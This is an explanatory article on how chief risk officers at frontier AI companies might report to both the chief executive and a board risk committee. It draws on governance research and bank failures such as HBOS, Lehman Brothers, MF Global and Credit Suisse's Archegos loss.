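# Chief Risk Officers in AI Companies: Reporting to the Chief Executive and the Board Risk Committee

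## What is a chief risk officer, and what does reporting to someone mean?

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the most senior executive responsible for assessing and monitoring a company's risks. The role comes from finance, where the CRO monitors lending and trading but doesn't run either. US law requires the CRO of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and a committee of the board of directors. Some researchers and rule-writers want a similar arrangement at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its effect would depend on what "report to" means, which depends on who holds power over whom inside a company.

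### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets the company's broad direction and answers to the shareholders for the results. At some AI companies, a nonprofit or a trust holds part of the power to choose directors. The chief executive leads management, meaning the executives in charge of research, products, finance and so on. The board gives management money and authority but keeps certain decisions for itself, including how much risk the company may take, which is called its risk appetite.

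Some directors also hold a management job. The chief executive, for example, often sits on the board and in some countries may chair it. A non-executive director has no management job, and an independent director must also be free of other undue influence. A large shareholder, or a partner in a law firm that works for the company, may therefore be non-executive without being independent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the financial authorities of major economies coordinate, drew this distinction in its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), a survey of national regulators and 36 banks and broker-dealers.

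Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees of their own members, typically one for audit, one for pay and, in most large banks, one for risk. A board risk committee is a standing committee of directors that oversees how management handles risk and advises the full board on risk appetite. The questionnaire that the FSB sent to regulators for its *Thematic review on risk governance* (2012) excluded committees of managers from the definition, whatever their name. The distinction also matters at AI companies, where a "safety committee" may consist entirely of employees who answer to the chief executive.

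Non-executive directors work part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they are supposed to oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the work and hold the information, and they may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. The board can be misinformed even if nobody lies. Suppose a company tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities and gets ambiguous results. The directors see only a short summary from executives who have already promised customers a launch date, and whether they learn that the results were ambiguous depends on a few choices of wording. Too much information can also leave directors uninformed. The FSB found that before the 2008 financial crisis, many bank directors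 received risk information that was too long and hard to follow for them to do their job.

### The job and its title

By most accounts, James Lam was the first person to hold the title, becoming CRO of GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in 1993. Power (2005), in *Organizational responses to risk*, traces the post back to him. Lam told Insurance Business, a trade magazine, that when he was ordering business cards, he asked his boss what his title should be and was told to make one up. "Chief information officer" was then becoming an accepted title for an executive who brought a company's scattered technology together, and Lam adapted it for risk. The job was much wider than buying insurance, as Power notes, and over the next decade a number of large companies created the post or an equivalent. Regulators took a stronger interest after the 2008 crisis. The FSB's 2013 review found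 that almost all the firms it surveyed had a CRO responsible for the whole firm.

Unlike other executives, the CRO is independent of the business. A head of trading also thinks about risk, but earns a bonus from the trades. For the same reason, the FSB warns against "dual-hatting", where the CRO also holds another executive post such as chief financial officer.

In news about AI companies, "CRO" often stands for chief revenue officer, who is in charge of sales, or chief research officer, who is in charge of developing models. Both run the kind of activity that a chief risk officer is there to check. A company may also have someone who does much of a chief risk officer's job under another title, such as head of safety. Because titles are weak evidence of who does the job, it is more useful to ask what powers a person has and who has authority over them.

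### The parts of a reporting line

In an ordinary job, the boss an employee reports to holds every power that matters over that employee. For a senior executive such as a CRO, a company can split those powers among several people. The powers are to set the CRO's tasks, receive the CRO's reports, judge the CRO's performance each year, set the CRO's pay, and appoint and dismiss the CRO. Whoever receives the reports may be able to soften them before passing them on. A reporting line formally determines who holds each power.

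A full reporting line to the board, or to one of its committees, gives that body power over the officer as well as the officer's reports. The FSB describes this most clearly for internal auditors: whoever the chief auditor reports to directly decides the auditor's pay, carries out the annual appraisal and approves the budget. The auditor may still go to the chief executive on day-to-day administrative matters, provided the board makes the substantive decisions. A "dotted" line, named for how companies draw it on organisation charts, carries only information. The CRO may send the committee a report or speak at its meetings, but the chief executive alone decides the CRO's bonus and future.

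In dual reporting, the CRO reports directly to both the chief executive and a board committee. The two can divide the powers in different ways, and the last column below shows one possibility. Its entries on tasks and appraisal follow the FSB's recommendations for banks. Its entry on dismissal follows what the FSB found that regulators in Singapore expected.

| Power over the CRO | Line to the chief executive only | With a dotted line to the board committee | Dual reporting, one version |
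|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the tasks | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive day to day; committee reviews the objectives |
| Receives the reports | Chief executive | Chief executive and committee | Chief executive and committee |
| Appraises | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive, with a review by the committee |
| Sets pay | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive proposes, committee approves |
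| Appoints and dismisses | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive proposes, board approves |

The middle arrangement is easy to mistake for the last one because the CRO attends committee meetings in both. The FSB ran into this problem when it surveyed firms. Most had given the CRO a direct line to the chief executive, but only a few required one to the board. Many said their CRO could "access" the board, generally through the risk committee, but the FSB could not establish how this worked in practice. Only a few mentioned that the chair of the risk committee took part in appraising the CRO. On that evidence, many banks that described a link to the board four or five years after the crisis probably had a dotted line.

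Private meetings are a partial remedy. The FSB wants the CRO to meet directors periodically without other managers present, so the CRO can speak without the chief executive listening. These meetings don't address the chief executive's influence over the CRO's bonus.

### The three lines

Companies also need to specify which staff create risk, which check it and which review those checks. The best-known scheme for this is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association. It began in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense", but the IIA later dropped "of Defense" after critics objected that a business succeeds only by taking risks. The current version dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that it keeps the core structure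 of its predecessor.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is the policy it publishes for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would stand where in such a company:

- The first line is the people who run the activity that creates the risk. A research lead in charge of training a model belongs here, and is also the person who must limit the harm it could do, for example by letting outsiders use it only through a controlled interface.
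- The second line is the people who assess, monitor and challenge the first, usually under the CRO. A risk team might count incidents across all the company's models and dispute a research lead's view that a safeguard is good enough.
- The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether it can rely on the other two. Auditors might look for ways in which researchers could get round a policy that obliges them to assess the effects of their work on society.

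In Schuett's version, the CRO reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, an arrangement called dual reporting. The IIA also allows for this, writing in the 2024 edition of its paper that organisations may want their CRO to have a direct line to the board and that regulators may require one.

The IIA attached two qualifications that matter for any AI company thinking of copying banks. First, managing the risk remains the first line's job, even where the law gives the CRO a line to the board, so a research lead who hands a dangerous model to the risk team is still responsible for the danger. Second, because second-line staff take part in management's decisions, they are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A line to the board can therefore give the CRO some independence, but not full independence.

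Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, argues that the 2026 definition of the second line is too broad. It covers anyone who gives expertise, support, monitoring or challenge, which he says takes in much of the company. An information security team, for example, does first-line work when it designs and operates controls, but it also advises and challenges others. Marks also doesn't see which board decisions the Three Lines Model would change. His complaint applies to AI companies too. A safety team that builds an AI model's safeguards and then judges whether they suffice does both kinds of work, and the IIA's paper allows this. The labels are still useful because applying them requires someone to ask which of the two jobs a team is doing when it approves a launch.

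There is little evidence that the model reduces risk, although it is widely used. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risks to an acceptable level, and he notes that companies adapt it so freely that comparison is hard. Older criticisms of its use in banks also apply directly to the CRO. Critics said that second-line staff were too close to the people making the profits and often lacked the expertise to challenge them.

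### The risk officer and the auditor

Two senior people may inform the board about risk, and outsiders often confuse them. The CRO tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells it how far it can trust the CRO's account. The chief audit executive might report, to use Schuett's example, that the method for evaluating risks is flawed.

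In the earlier example of ambiguous model tests, the CRO might tell the risk committee that the model falls below the danger level in the company's safety framework, and that the remaining risk is within the board's appetite. The chief audit executive would assess how the CRO reached that conclusion rather than offer a rival estimate. The auditor might report that the people who ran the tests had also built the model and wanted to release it, a weakness Schuett considers common during development, or that nobody tested for one of the abilities the framework covers. Both officers could be right, because the CRO's estimate may be the best available and still deserve little confidence.

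The auditor has a stronger tie to the board than the CRO does. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets privately with the auditor. Any reporting line to management is administrative. This is possible because auditors stay out of the decisions they later examine. A CRO takes part in those decisions by attending launch meetings, helping to design limits and arguing for changes. If a chief audit executive also takes on risk management, internal audit is no longer independent on those matters, and the IIA wants a qualified third party to give the board assurance on them.

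Banks have nevertheless been making the CRO's position more like the internal auditor's. The FSB observed in 2013 that changes in how firms staffed, paid and supervised their risk functions were bringing those functions up to a standard internal audit had met for years. It encouraged firms to ask whether the remaining differences between the two were justified.

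## Why would an AI company have its risk chief report to both the chief executive and the board?

The reasons for having internal audit report to the board don't automatically apply to a CRO, who takes part in management's decisions. There are four main arguments for dual reporting, and they don't all support the same reporting line.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | News of a danger passes through several managers before it reaches the board. Each has reasons to soften it. | The board needs a route that bypasses those managers. |
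| Conflict of interest | People who gain from a release tend to underrate its risks. Heads of research and product gain from releases, and so does the chief executive. | Someone outside their control should assess the risk. |
| Access | Senior executives settle most of a launch before the board hears of it. People who report to the chief executive take part in those discussions. | The CRO should report to the chief executive. |
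| A second source | The board has to oversee the chief executive. It can't do so if everything it knows comes from the chief executive. | The board needs its own line to someone inside the company. |

Only the access argument supports having the risk chief report to the chief executive. The other three support reporting to the board, though none of them establishes how much power should come with that reporting line.

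### Filtering

People at each level of management have incentives to look successful and pass on good news. Senior managers may therefore receive only a small fraction of the information they need about risks, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from the research organisation SaferAI (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The proposal gives no data on how common this is and treats it as a problem of company culture rather than of reporting lines.

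An example with invented numbers shows what a second route to the board could add. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a new model sometimes gives real help with cyberattacks. The warning goes to the team lead, then to the head of research, then to the chief executive, who decides what the board hears. If each of the three has a 0.8 probability of passing it on intact, the chance that the board hears it intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, even though every manager is fairly honest.

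Now the company appoints a CRO who reads the test results and reports to the board's risk committee. This route works 70 per cent of the time, whatever the managers do. The board misses the warning only if both routes fail, which happens about 15 per cent of the time (0.488 × 0.3), so it hears the warning about 85 per cent of the time.

Most of that gain depends on the two routes being independent. Suppose the chief executive sets the CRO's bonus, and the CRO stays silent whenever the chief executive would rather the board didn't know. Both routes now need a willing chief executive, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Even then, the warning fails to arrive if either of the two lower managers stops it (a probability of 0.36) and the CRO's route also fails (0.3). The board's chance of hearing it is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.36 × 0.3), or 71 per cent, and would rise only to 80 per cent if the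 CRO's route had no other failures.

The difference is much larger under a chief executive who badly wants a launch. In the second row below, this chief executive is assumed to pass on only 30 per cent of warnings, while everyone else behaves as before.

| Chief executive passes on | Managers only | With an independent CRO | With a CRO the chief executive controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of warnings | 51% | 85% | 71% |
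| 30% of warnings | 19% | 76% | 27% |

A CRO controlled by the chief executive adds 20 percentage points in the first case but only 8 in the second, where the board has a greater need for another route.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the chain if the team lead decides what both the head of research and the CRO see. The first row's 85 per cent again falls to 71, and no reporting line to the board can fix that. Schuett reports that critics of the three lines model in banks warned that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A CRO therefore needs direct access to test results as well as to directors.

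Filtering is also useful, because managers stop mistaken warnings as well as sound ones. If directors heard every worry from every tester, they would soon have the kind of unreadable reports that the FSB found in banks before 2008. The CRO has to filter too, so the argument for reporting to the board is that someone with different incentives also decides which warnings directors see.

### Conflict of interest

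Campos and colleagues want the executives who make risk decisions to be different people from those who advise on them, because the decision-makers face deadlines and performance targets that can push safety aside. Their CRO therefore runs the risk management process but makes none of the risk decisions. Banking history offers some support for this. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto's (2015) criticism that first-line staff at banks had incentives to choose profit when it conflicted with reducing risk.

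This is a good reason to keep the CRO out of the research and product teams, but a company could do that by having the CRO report to the chief executive alone. The case for also reporting to the board assumes that the chief executive is a poor judge too, which is less obvious. Unlike a head of research, the chief executive answers for the whole company and would suffer from a disaster as well as from a delay. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company, whose losses don't appear in its accounts. A chief executive could therefore weigh the company's interests perfectly and still accept too much risk to the public.

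Directors may have the same conflict of interest if they own shares that would rise after a successful launch, in which case reporting to the board doesn't remove the conflict. A CRO paid mostly in shares also has a stake in the launch. The argument for reporting to the board is therefore strongest when the directors are independent and the CRO's pay doesn't depend on launches.

### Access to decisions

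Suppose the chief executive, the head of research and the finance chief agree in December to promise customers a new model in March. A CRO who works alongside them can object before they make the promise, when the schedule can still easily allow another month of testing. If the CRO worked only for a board committee, they might not learn of the plan until February, when adding that month would break a public commitment.

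Early access may matter even more in AI than this example suggests. Campos and colleagues point out that an AI system can pose risks during training, whereas an aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies. They want companies to do most of their risk work before the final training run. Some protections, such as strong security against theft, take a long time to build, and early work faces less pressure from a release date. Much of what a CRO should influence therefore happens months before a launch decision, in planning that directors rarely see.

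Giving the CRO a seat at those meetings without a reporting line to the chief executive may not be enough, because the chief executive also controls staff, budgets and the flow of informal information, and can easily leave out an executive who works for somebody else. Attending the meetings also doesn't guarantee influence, and a CRO who attends may adopt the attitude to risk of the executives responsible for profit, as critics said second-line staff in banks did. The need for access is a sound reason for the CRO to report to the chief executive, but that access makes some counterweight to the chief executive more necessary.

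### A second source for the board

Directors have powers that nobody else in the company has. Schuett's examples are replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety and blocking a partnership with the military. He argues that part-time directors need an "independent ally" inside the company to use such powers well. But he assigns that role to internal audit, and describes the CRO's line to the risk committee as complementary. A sceptic could agree with him about the board's ignorance and still ask why the committee needs to hear from the CRO as well as the auditor.

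The best reason is timing, because the CRO usually knows about a launch while the company can still change it, whereas an internal auditor may not review it until later. In late 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company that audited its release process once a year could launch three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues consider quarterly and even continuous auditing, but they warn that frequent audits get in the way of development and safety teams. Schuett notes that a common complaint in other industries is that internal audit steps in too late. The board therefore has reason to want the CRO's faster warnings as well as the auditor's more detached ones.

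Neither helps much if the board isn't independent. Gomez and colleagues repeat Schuett's concern that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If a founder is chief executive and also dominates the board, both of the CRO's reporting lines lead to the same person, and the odds are similar to those in the last column of the warning table.

### Other places to put the CRO

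A CRO who reports only to the chief executive has access to decisions and a clear place in management. This may work well under a cautious chief executive. But the protection disappears when the company most needs it, which is when the chief executive's own judgement is in doubt, because the chief executive can overrule the CRO, cut the CRO's bonus and decide whether the board hears of the disagreement.

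A CRO who reports only to the board can speak freely but becomes something like a second auditor. Directors who meet a few times a year can't direct the CRO's daily work, and executives have little reason to share early plans with someone they regard as the board's inspector. Nobody in management would clearly be in charge of the risk process, either.

A CRO who reports to the head of research has technical colleagues and gets information early, but the person whose models the CRO assesses also decides the CRO's pay. A head of research also has no authority over sales or customer contracts, which can create risks too.

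The general counsel, who heads the legal department, and the finance chief each focus on a particular kind of loss, though they look like safer choices because neither trains models. A general counsel tries to limit the company's legal liability, which a written record of known dangers can increase. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, report that participants in an expert workshop raised the concern that people suing an AI developer could use information about the risks it had identified as evidence. A CRO who works for the general counsel may therefore feel pressure to write less down. A finance chief is used to measuring risk by what the company could lose. Schuett observes that risk teams at large technology companies already deal mostly with business risks such as litigation and damage to reputation, and usually pay little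 attention to harm to society. Either placement would probably strengthen that habit, and would put one more manager between the CRO and the board.

### The case for keeping safety inside research

The opposite design puts safety staff in the research organisation, under the head of model development. OpenAI moved towards this design when it merged safety with research. One serious argument for it is that people who work on a model every day know where its tests are weak and which results are surprising. A separate risk team may lack the skill to tell a reassuring result from one produced by a badly designed test, a weakness that critics also saw in banks. The problem is worse in AI because this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour weakens fast as people find new ways around its safeguards, and that checking it takes scarce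 specialists and close links with the training process.

Safety researchers inside the team can also change what the company builds. They can argue about training data and safeguards before these are decided, whereas a later reviewer may only be able to approve or delay the model. The design also makes safety part of the job of the people who create the risk. If a separate department exists to catch problems, researchers may come to treat safety as that department's responsibility. This design is consistent with the IIA's principle that the first line must manage its own risks.

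The usual reply to the case for keeping safety staff in research is that they can stay there while a smaller group under the CRO tests their conclusions. Nearly all the arguments for keeping them there concern who should find dangers and build protections against them. It doesn't follow that the same people should decide whether the protections are good enough. A researcher who has spent six months on a safeguard is the best person to explain how it works but a poor choice to certify it, especially if the head of research has promised a launch.

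A separate risk function has merit, but it is expensive to staff. The CRO's group needs people who can read the test results and rerun the tests, and the research team wants the same people. Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which in his view rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. If the CRO can't recruit qualified people, the CRO will only repeat the research team's conclusions to the board. A small company with few specialists might reduce risk more by keeping them together in research and paying outsiders to check their work. The case for a separate risk function gets stronger as the company grows and can afford two sets of experts.

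### Two superiors and blurred accountability

Another objection is that a CRO with two superiors leaves nobody clearly in charge. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) on the three lines in general: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He agrees that splitting responsibility for AI risk between executives can dilute it. The chief executive might want a review finished by Friday while the committee wants another month of tests. After a harmful release, the chief executive could say that the CRO had direct access to the board and raised no alarm, and the directors could answer that they had relied on management.

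Companies can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. Campos and colleagues want a named senior manager other than the CRO to own each risk. Schuett makes the CRO the single point of accountability for the risk management process, while the executives in charge of research and products remain responsible for the risks their work creates. Under this division, executives who approve a harmful release are accountable for that decision, and the CRO is accountable for whether the assessment was sound and reached both the chief executive and the board.

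The division is hard to maintain in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found only one detailed description of a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. An officer who has approved a launch can no longer give detached advice about it.

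Even when duties are clear, the chief executive and the risk committee can disagree about the CRO's performance. Suppose the chief executive rates the CRO as obstructive and the committee rates the same work as excellent. If the chief executive's view decides the bonus, the reporting line to the board is only secondary. If the committee's view always wins, the chief executive may stop confiding in the CRO, who would then lose some access. The company has to choose whose view prevails on which decisions. The committee has the better claim to decide pay and dismissal, since a chief executive could use those powers to silence a warning. Daily priorities are better left to the chief executive, because directors aren't there to set them.

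### What researchers and experts have proposed

Schuett's three-lines proposal is more specific about reporting lines. The CRO reports to both the chief executive and the board risk committee, while the chief auditor is connected to a separate audit committee. Schuett suggests that large technology companies widen the duties of their existing risk teams, because a new team just for AI could blur responsibilities. Smaller AI developers usually have no such team and would have to create one or assign the work to people elsewhere in the company. He acknowledges that his case for the three lines is theoretical and often rests on "abstract plausibility considerations", so studies of banks are the closest thing to a test.

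The SaferAI proposal from Campos and colleagues includes a CRO, a central risk team and a board risk committee, but its governance section doesn't specify whom the CRO reports to. The central team prepares risk information for both senior management and the board. Only the internal auditors have a special reporting line to the board. An AI company could follow all of this and still have a CRO whose pay and job depend entirely on the chief executive.

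Expert opinion in 2023 was favourable but no more precise. Between 26 April and 8 May that year, Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, about half from AGI companies and most of the rest from universities and civil society. Respondents rated 50 statements, some optional, so the number of answers varies.

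| AGI companies should have | Answers | Agreed strongly or somewhat | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| A chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| An internal audit team that reports directly to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |

Agreement for the committee and the CRO was slightly below the 85.2 per cent average across all 50 statements, mostly because some respondents were unfamiliar with them. Among those who did not answer "I don't know", 91 per cent supported the committee and 88 per cent supported the CRO.

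These figures show that specialists liked the idea of a CRO, but not that they wanted dual reporting, because the statement described the CRO only as a senior executive responsible for risk management. Of the three statements in the table, only the one on internal audit specified a reporting line. Support for that statement suggests that respondents had no general objection to staff who bypass the chief executive. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement across the survey, and they acknowledge that the sample probably favoured experts they already knew. They didn't ask for reasons, so the survey can't show which arguments for a CRO respondents found persuasive.

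Ratings of AI companies since then have also been based on whether a company has a risk officer, not on whom the officer reports to. One criterion in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is whether a company has "an executive risk officer with sufficient resources", and another is whether it has a system for reporting on risk to senior management and the board. A company could meet both with a dotted reporting line. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the 12 companies they assessed a zero for having an executive risk officer, but they scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, and some may do more than they publish.

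## Which bank failures led to the two reporting lines?

The idea of dual reporting spread after the 2008 financial crisis, though no single failure produced it. The crisis revealed that some banks had employed people who objected to the risks but lacked the standing to stop them. HBOS and Lehman Brothers are the best-known examples. Three later cases test the remedy. MF Global gave its CRO a lower position when no rule prevented it, and Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble after the reforms.

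| Company | What happened | Before or after the reforms | What became of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | Government rescue, October 2008 | Before | It reached the board, according to the risk manager who gave it and then lost his job |
| Lehman Brothers | Bankruptcy, September 2008 | Before | Senior management set the risk limits aside |
| MF Global | Bankruptcy, October 2011 | After the UK proposals, before the US rule | It reached the chief executive, who kept to his strategy |
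| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion loss, March 2021 | After | It stopped at a committee inside the investment bank |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Failure, March 2023 | After | The main warnings came from supervisors, and management was slow to act |

### HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002 to 2005. His job was narrower than a CRO's. He oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, and reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

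In February 2009, Moore told Parliament's Treasury Committee that he had known HBOS was "going too fast" and had told the board to slow down. He compared the job to trying to slow an oil tanker from a rowing boat, according to StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*. The Herald reported that Moore maintains the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004, after Moore had presented his findings to the audit committee and the board.

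HBOS and Crosby dispute Moore's account. The bank told the BBC that it made Moore redundant in a restructuring and replaced him with a banker of 20 years' experience. Moore says this is impossible because the regulator required banks to have someone in his role. Crosby said the allegations had no substance. According to Insurance Times' *HBOS whistleblower claims Treasury evidence withheld*, the FSA said that it and the accountants KPMG had investigated fully and found HBOS's changes appropriate. The FSA was not wholly detached, since Crosby had been its deputy chairman until he resigned over the affair.

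If Moore is right, he lacked protection from the chief executive, but filtering wasn't the problem because the directors heard him in person. Even a rule that only the board could dismiss him might not have been enough. By Moore's own account, Crosby told him that he had lost the confidence of key non-executives as well as executives.

If HBOS's account is right, the bank made Moore's position more senior when it replaced him. The BBC reported that his successor answered directly to the chief executive, and HBOS still needed rescuing about four years later. Neither HBOS's account nor Moore's shows that reporting to the board would have saved the bank, though Moore's is a good argument for controlling who can dismiss a risk officer.

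### Lehman Brothers

Lehman had roughly 450 risk staff by 2008, according to an appendix to the report by Anton Valukas, the examiner whom the US bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse (Valukas, 2010). The firm also had limits, including one on the size of any single transaction. Valukas told Congress that management decided in late 2006 to disregard that limit because Lehman had lost profitable deals by following it. Lehman then completed dozens of transactions far above the limits of the business unit concerned.

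By the summer of 2007, some executives doubted that Lehman could fund everything it had promised to finance. One of them, Ian Lowitt, said that this was why a firm has limits and that "markets do seize up."

Madelyn Antoncic, the CRO during this period, resisted an increase in the firm's risk appetite in 2007. In the third quarter of that year, Lehman replaced her with its finance chief, who had no risk management experience. This account comes from Financial Training Partners, a training company, and is weaker evidence than the examiner's findings about the limits, but it is consistent with them. A reporting line to the chairman would not have given Antoncic an independent hearing, because Richard Fuld was both chairman and chief executive. She would have needed access to the outside directors.

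Better access to the board would not have fixed Lehman's risk figures. The bank regularly calculated what it could lose in a bad market but left out its riskiest property and private equity investments, according to a Los Angeles Times column, *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault*. A CRO who took the results straight to a board committee would have falsely reassured it unless she also explained what was missing. Even then, the directors might not have backed her, as suggested by the column's summary of their usual explanation, that it had seemed like a good idea at the time.

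CNNMoney (2010) reported that Valukas described the executives' behaviour as ranging from "non-culpable errors of business judgment" to manipulation of the balance sheet, and he thought the worsening economy had done more to cause Lehman's plight than Lehman had done to worsen the economy. Lehman therefore supports only a limited case for reform, which is that its managers could remove a safeguard because it was expensive, and nobody outside management stopped them.

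### What the Walker Review concluded

In the same month that Moore's evidence became public, the British prime minister asked Sir David Walker to review how UK banks were governed. Walker published draft proposals in July 2009 and the final version, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (Walker, 2009), that November. He blamed boards as well as managers. According to StrategicRisk's *A UK government review of corporate governance encourages non execs and shareholders*, he said that poor governance had made the crisis much worse and that many boards had not properly understood the type and scale of the risks their banks were running.

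Walker wanted large banks to have a board risk committee, led by a non-executive chair, that would scrutinise big transactions and block them if necessary. The CRO would be independent of the business units and would report both to this committee and to the chief executive or finance director, according to The In-House Lawyer's *Walker Review*. Macknight (2010), a financial journalist, writes that the bank could dismiss the CRO only with the board's agreement.

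At HBOS, Moore already reported to the finance chief, and Walker would have let that continue. Walker would have added a formal second reporting line to directors and required a board decision before Moore could lose his job. The power to block transactions addresses a different weakness. At Lehman, the managers who wanted the large deals could also waive the limit on them.

International supervisors also supported having chief risk officers report to both the chief executive and the board risk committee in the Financial Stability Board's 2013 recommendations. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, later required both reporting lines at large banks.

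Critics doubted parts of Walker's plan. Lawyers at Mayer Brown warned that giving the CRO and the risk committee prominent roles could make risk look like a subject for specialists, when every director should be watching it. The Institute of Directors, in *The Walker Review of corporate governance*, an assessment of the July draft, thought the proposals on training directors and evaluating boards did not go far enough. This is a serious problem if directors had not understood the risks, because a direct line from the CRO achieves little when directors can't understand the reports. The Institute also thought that several of the proposals on risk and pay would be irrelevant or undesirable outside finance, so Walker's support for dual reporting doesn't automatically extend to AI companies.

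### MF Global

MF Global was an American commodities broker rather than a bank. After an earlier trading incident, consultants advised it to appoint a CRO for the whole company. It hired Michael Roseman, who held the post from August 2008 to January 2011 and reported directly to the chief executive.

Jon Corzine, a former governor of New Jersey, became MF Global's chief executive in 2010. The House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) opens with his remark that May that he did not expect the company to take enough risk for credit rating agencies to think it had changed its business. By October, its bets on European government debt were approaching $3.5 billion to $4 billion, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Former MF Global Official Says He Warned Corzine*. Roseman told a House subcommittee that he took his concerns to Corzine and others, but that his risk scenarios were challenged,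 CNNMoney (2012) reported. Roseman lost his job in January 2011.

The bets grew to $6.3 billion, and MF Global went bankrupt that October. About $1.2 billion was missing from customers' accounts, a separate scandal unrelated to Roseman's warnings.

Roseman and his successor, Michael Stockman, disagreed about why MF Global had changed its CRO. Roseman said his views on risk "certainly played a factor", according to Fox Business' *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings*. Stockman denied that the company had hired him as a "yes man". In his written testimony, Stockman (2012) said the company was turning itself into a full-scale investment bank and wanted a CRO with suitable experience. Both explanations could be true.

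The change in the job is easier to establish. Stockman testified that he reported to the chief operating officer, who ranked one level below Roseman's old boss. He had about 60 staff and still gave risk analyses to senior management and the board. But according to an opinion column in American Banker, he repeatedly told the subcommittee that he had not been present for key executive decisions. He also said that he had no formal responsibility for managing liquidity (the company's ability to pay its bills on time) and that he first saw the final version of an emergency plan when congressional staff sent it to him.

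Of the five cases, MF Global most clearly supports fixing the CRO's position by rule, because a rule would have stopped the company from moving the post down a level. The rule might not have kept Roseman in the job, since that would have depended on whether directors were willing to overrule Corzine.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

By 2021, board risk committees and group-wide CROs were normal at large banks. Credit Suisse had both when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos, which invested the fortune of the American financier Bill Hwang. Contracts called swaps let Archegos gain or lose money as if it owned shares, and the bank held a deposit, known as margin, to cover possible losses. In 2019, the bank agreed to cut the standard deposit on new swaps from an average of 20 per cent of their value to 7.5 per cent. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay.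 The bank's loss was more than 340 times the $16 million in revenue it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

Four directors then investigated with the law firm Paul, Weiss, whose team conducted over 80 interviews. Readers can trace the warning upwards through their findings in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

1. **The limits.** In July 2020, the bank's estimate of what it could lose in a severe market crash if Archegos defaulted was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. Risk staff agreed to judge Archegos by a milder crash instead. They later doubled the limit, at about the time they downgraded the client's credit rating.
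2. **The analyst.** In September 2020, the second-line analyst covering Archegos told his supervisor that the business's own risk unit was no longer reliable. A former salesman who had looked after the Archegos account now ran it. The supervisor agreed, but when they pressed the unit, its staff told them that it was making progress.
3. **The committee.** The analyst's department took Archegos to a new committee of managers, which the CRO of the investment bank co-chaired. The committee set no deadline for reducing the risk and did not return to the subject for nearly six months. On 8 March 2021, it heard that Archegos's swaps amounted to about four times those of the next-largest client. It decided to ask for another $250 million of margin if talks stalled, although the proposal already before Archegos called for about $1.3 billion. The bank never collected the $250 million.
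4. **The top.** The investment bank's CRO does not appear to have told his boss, the CRO of the whole group, who recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March. Archegos defaulted the next day.

The board's papers mentioned Archegos once, in December 2020, on page 47 of an appendix, and the minutes recorded no discussion of it. The group CRO had never received a warning about Archegos, so he or she could not have passed one to the board through a direct reporting line.

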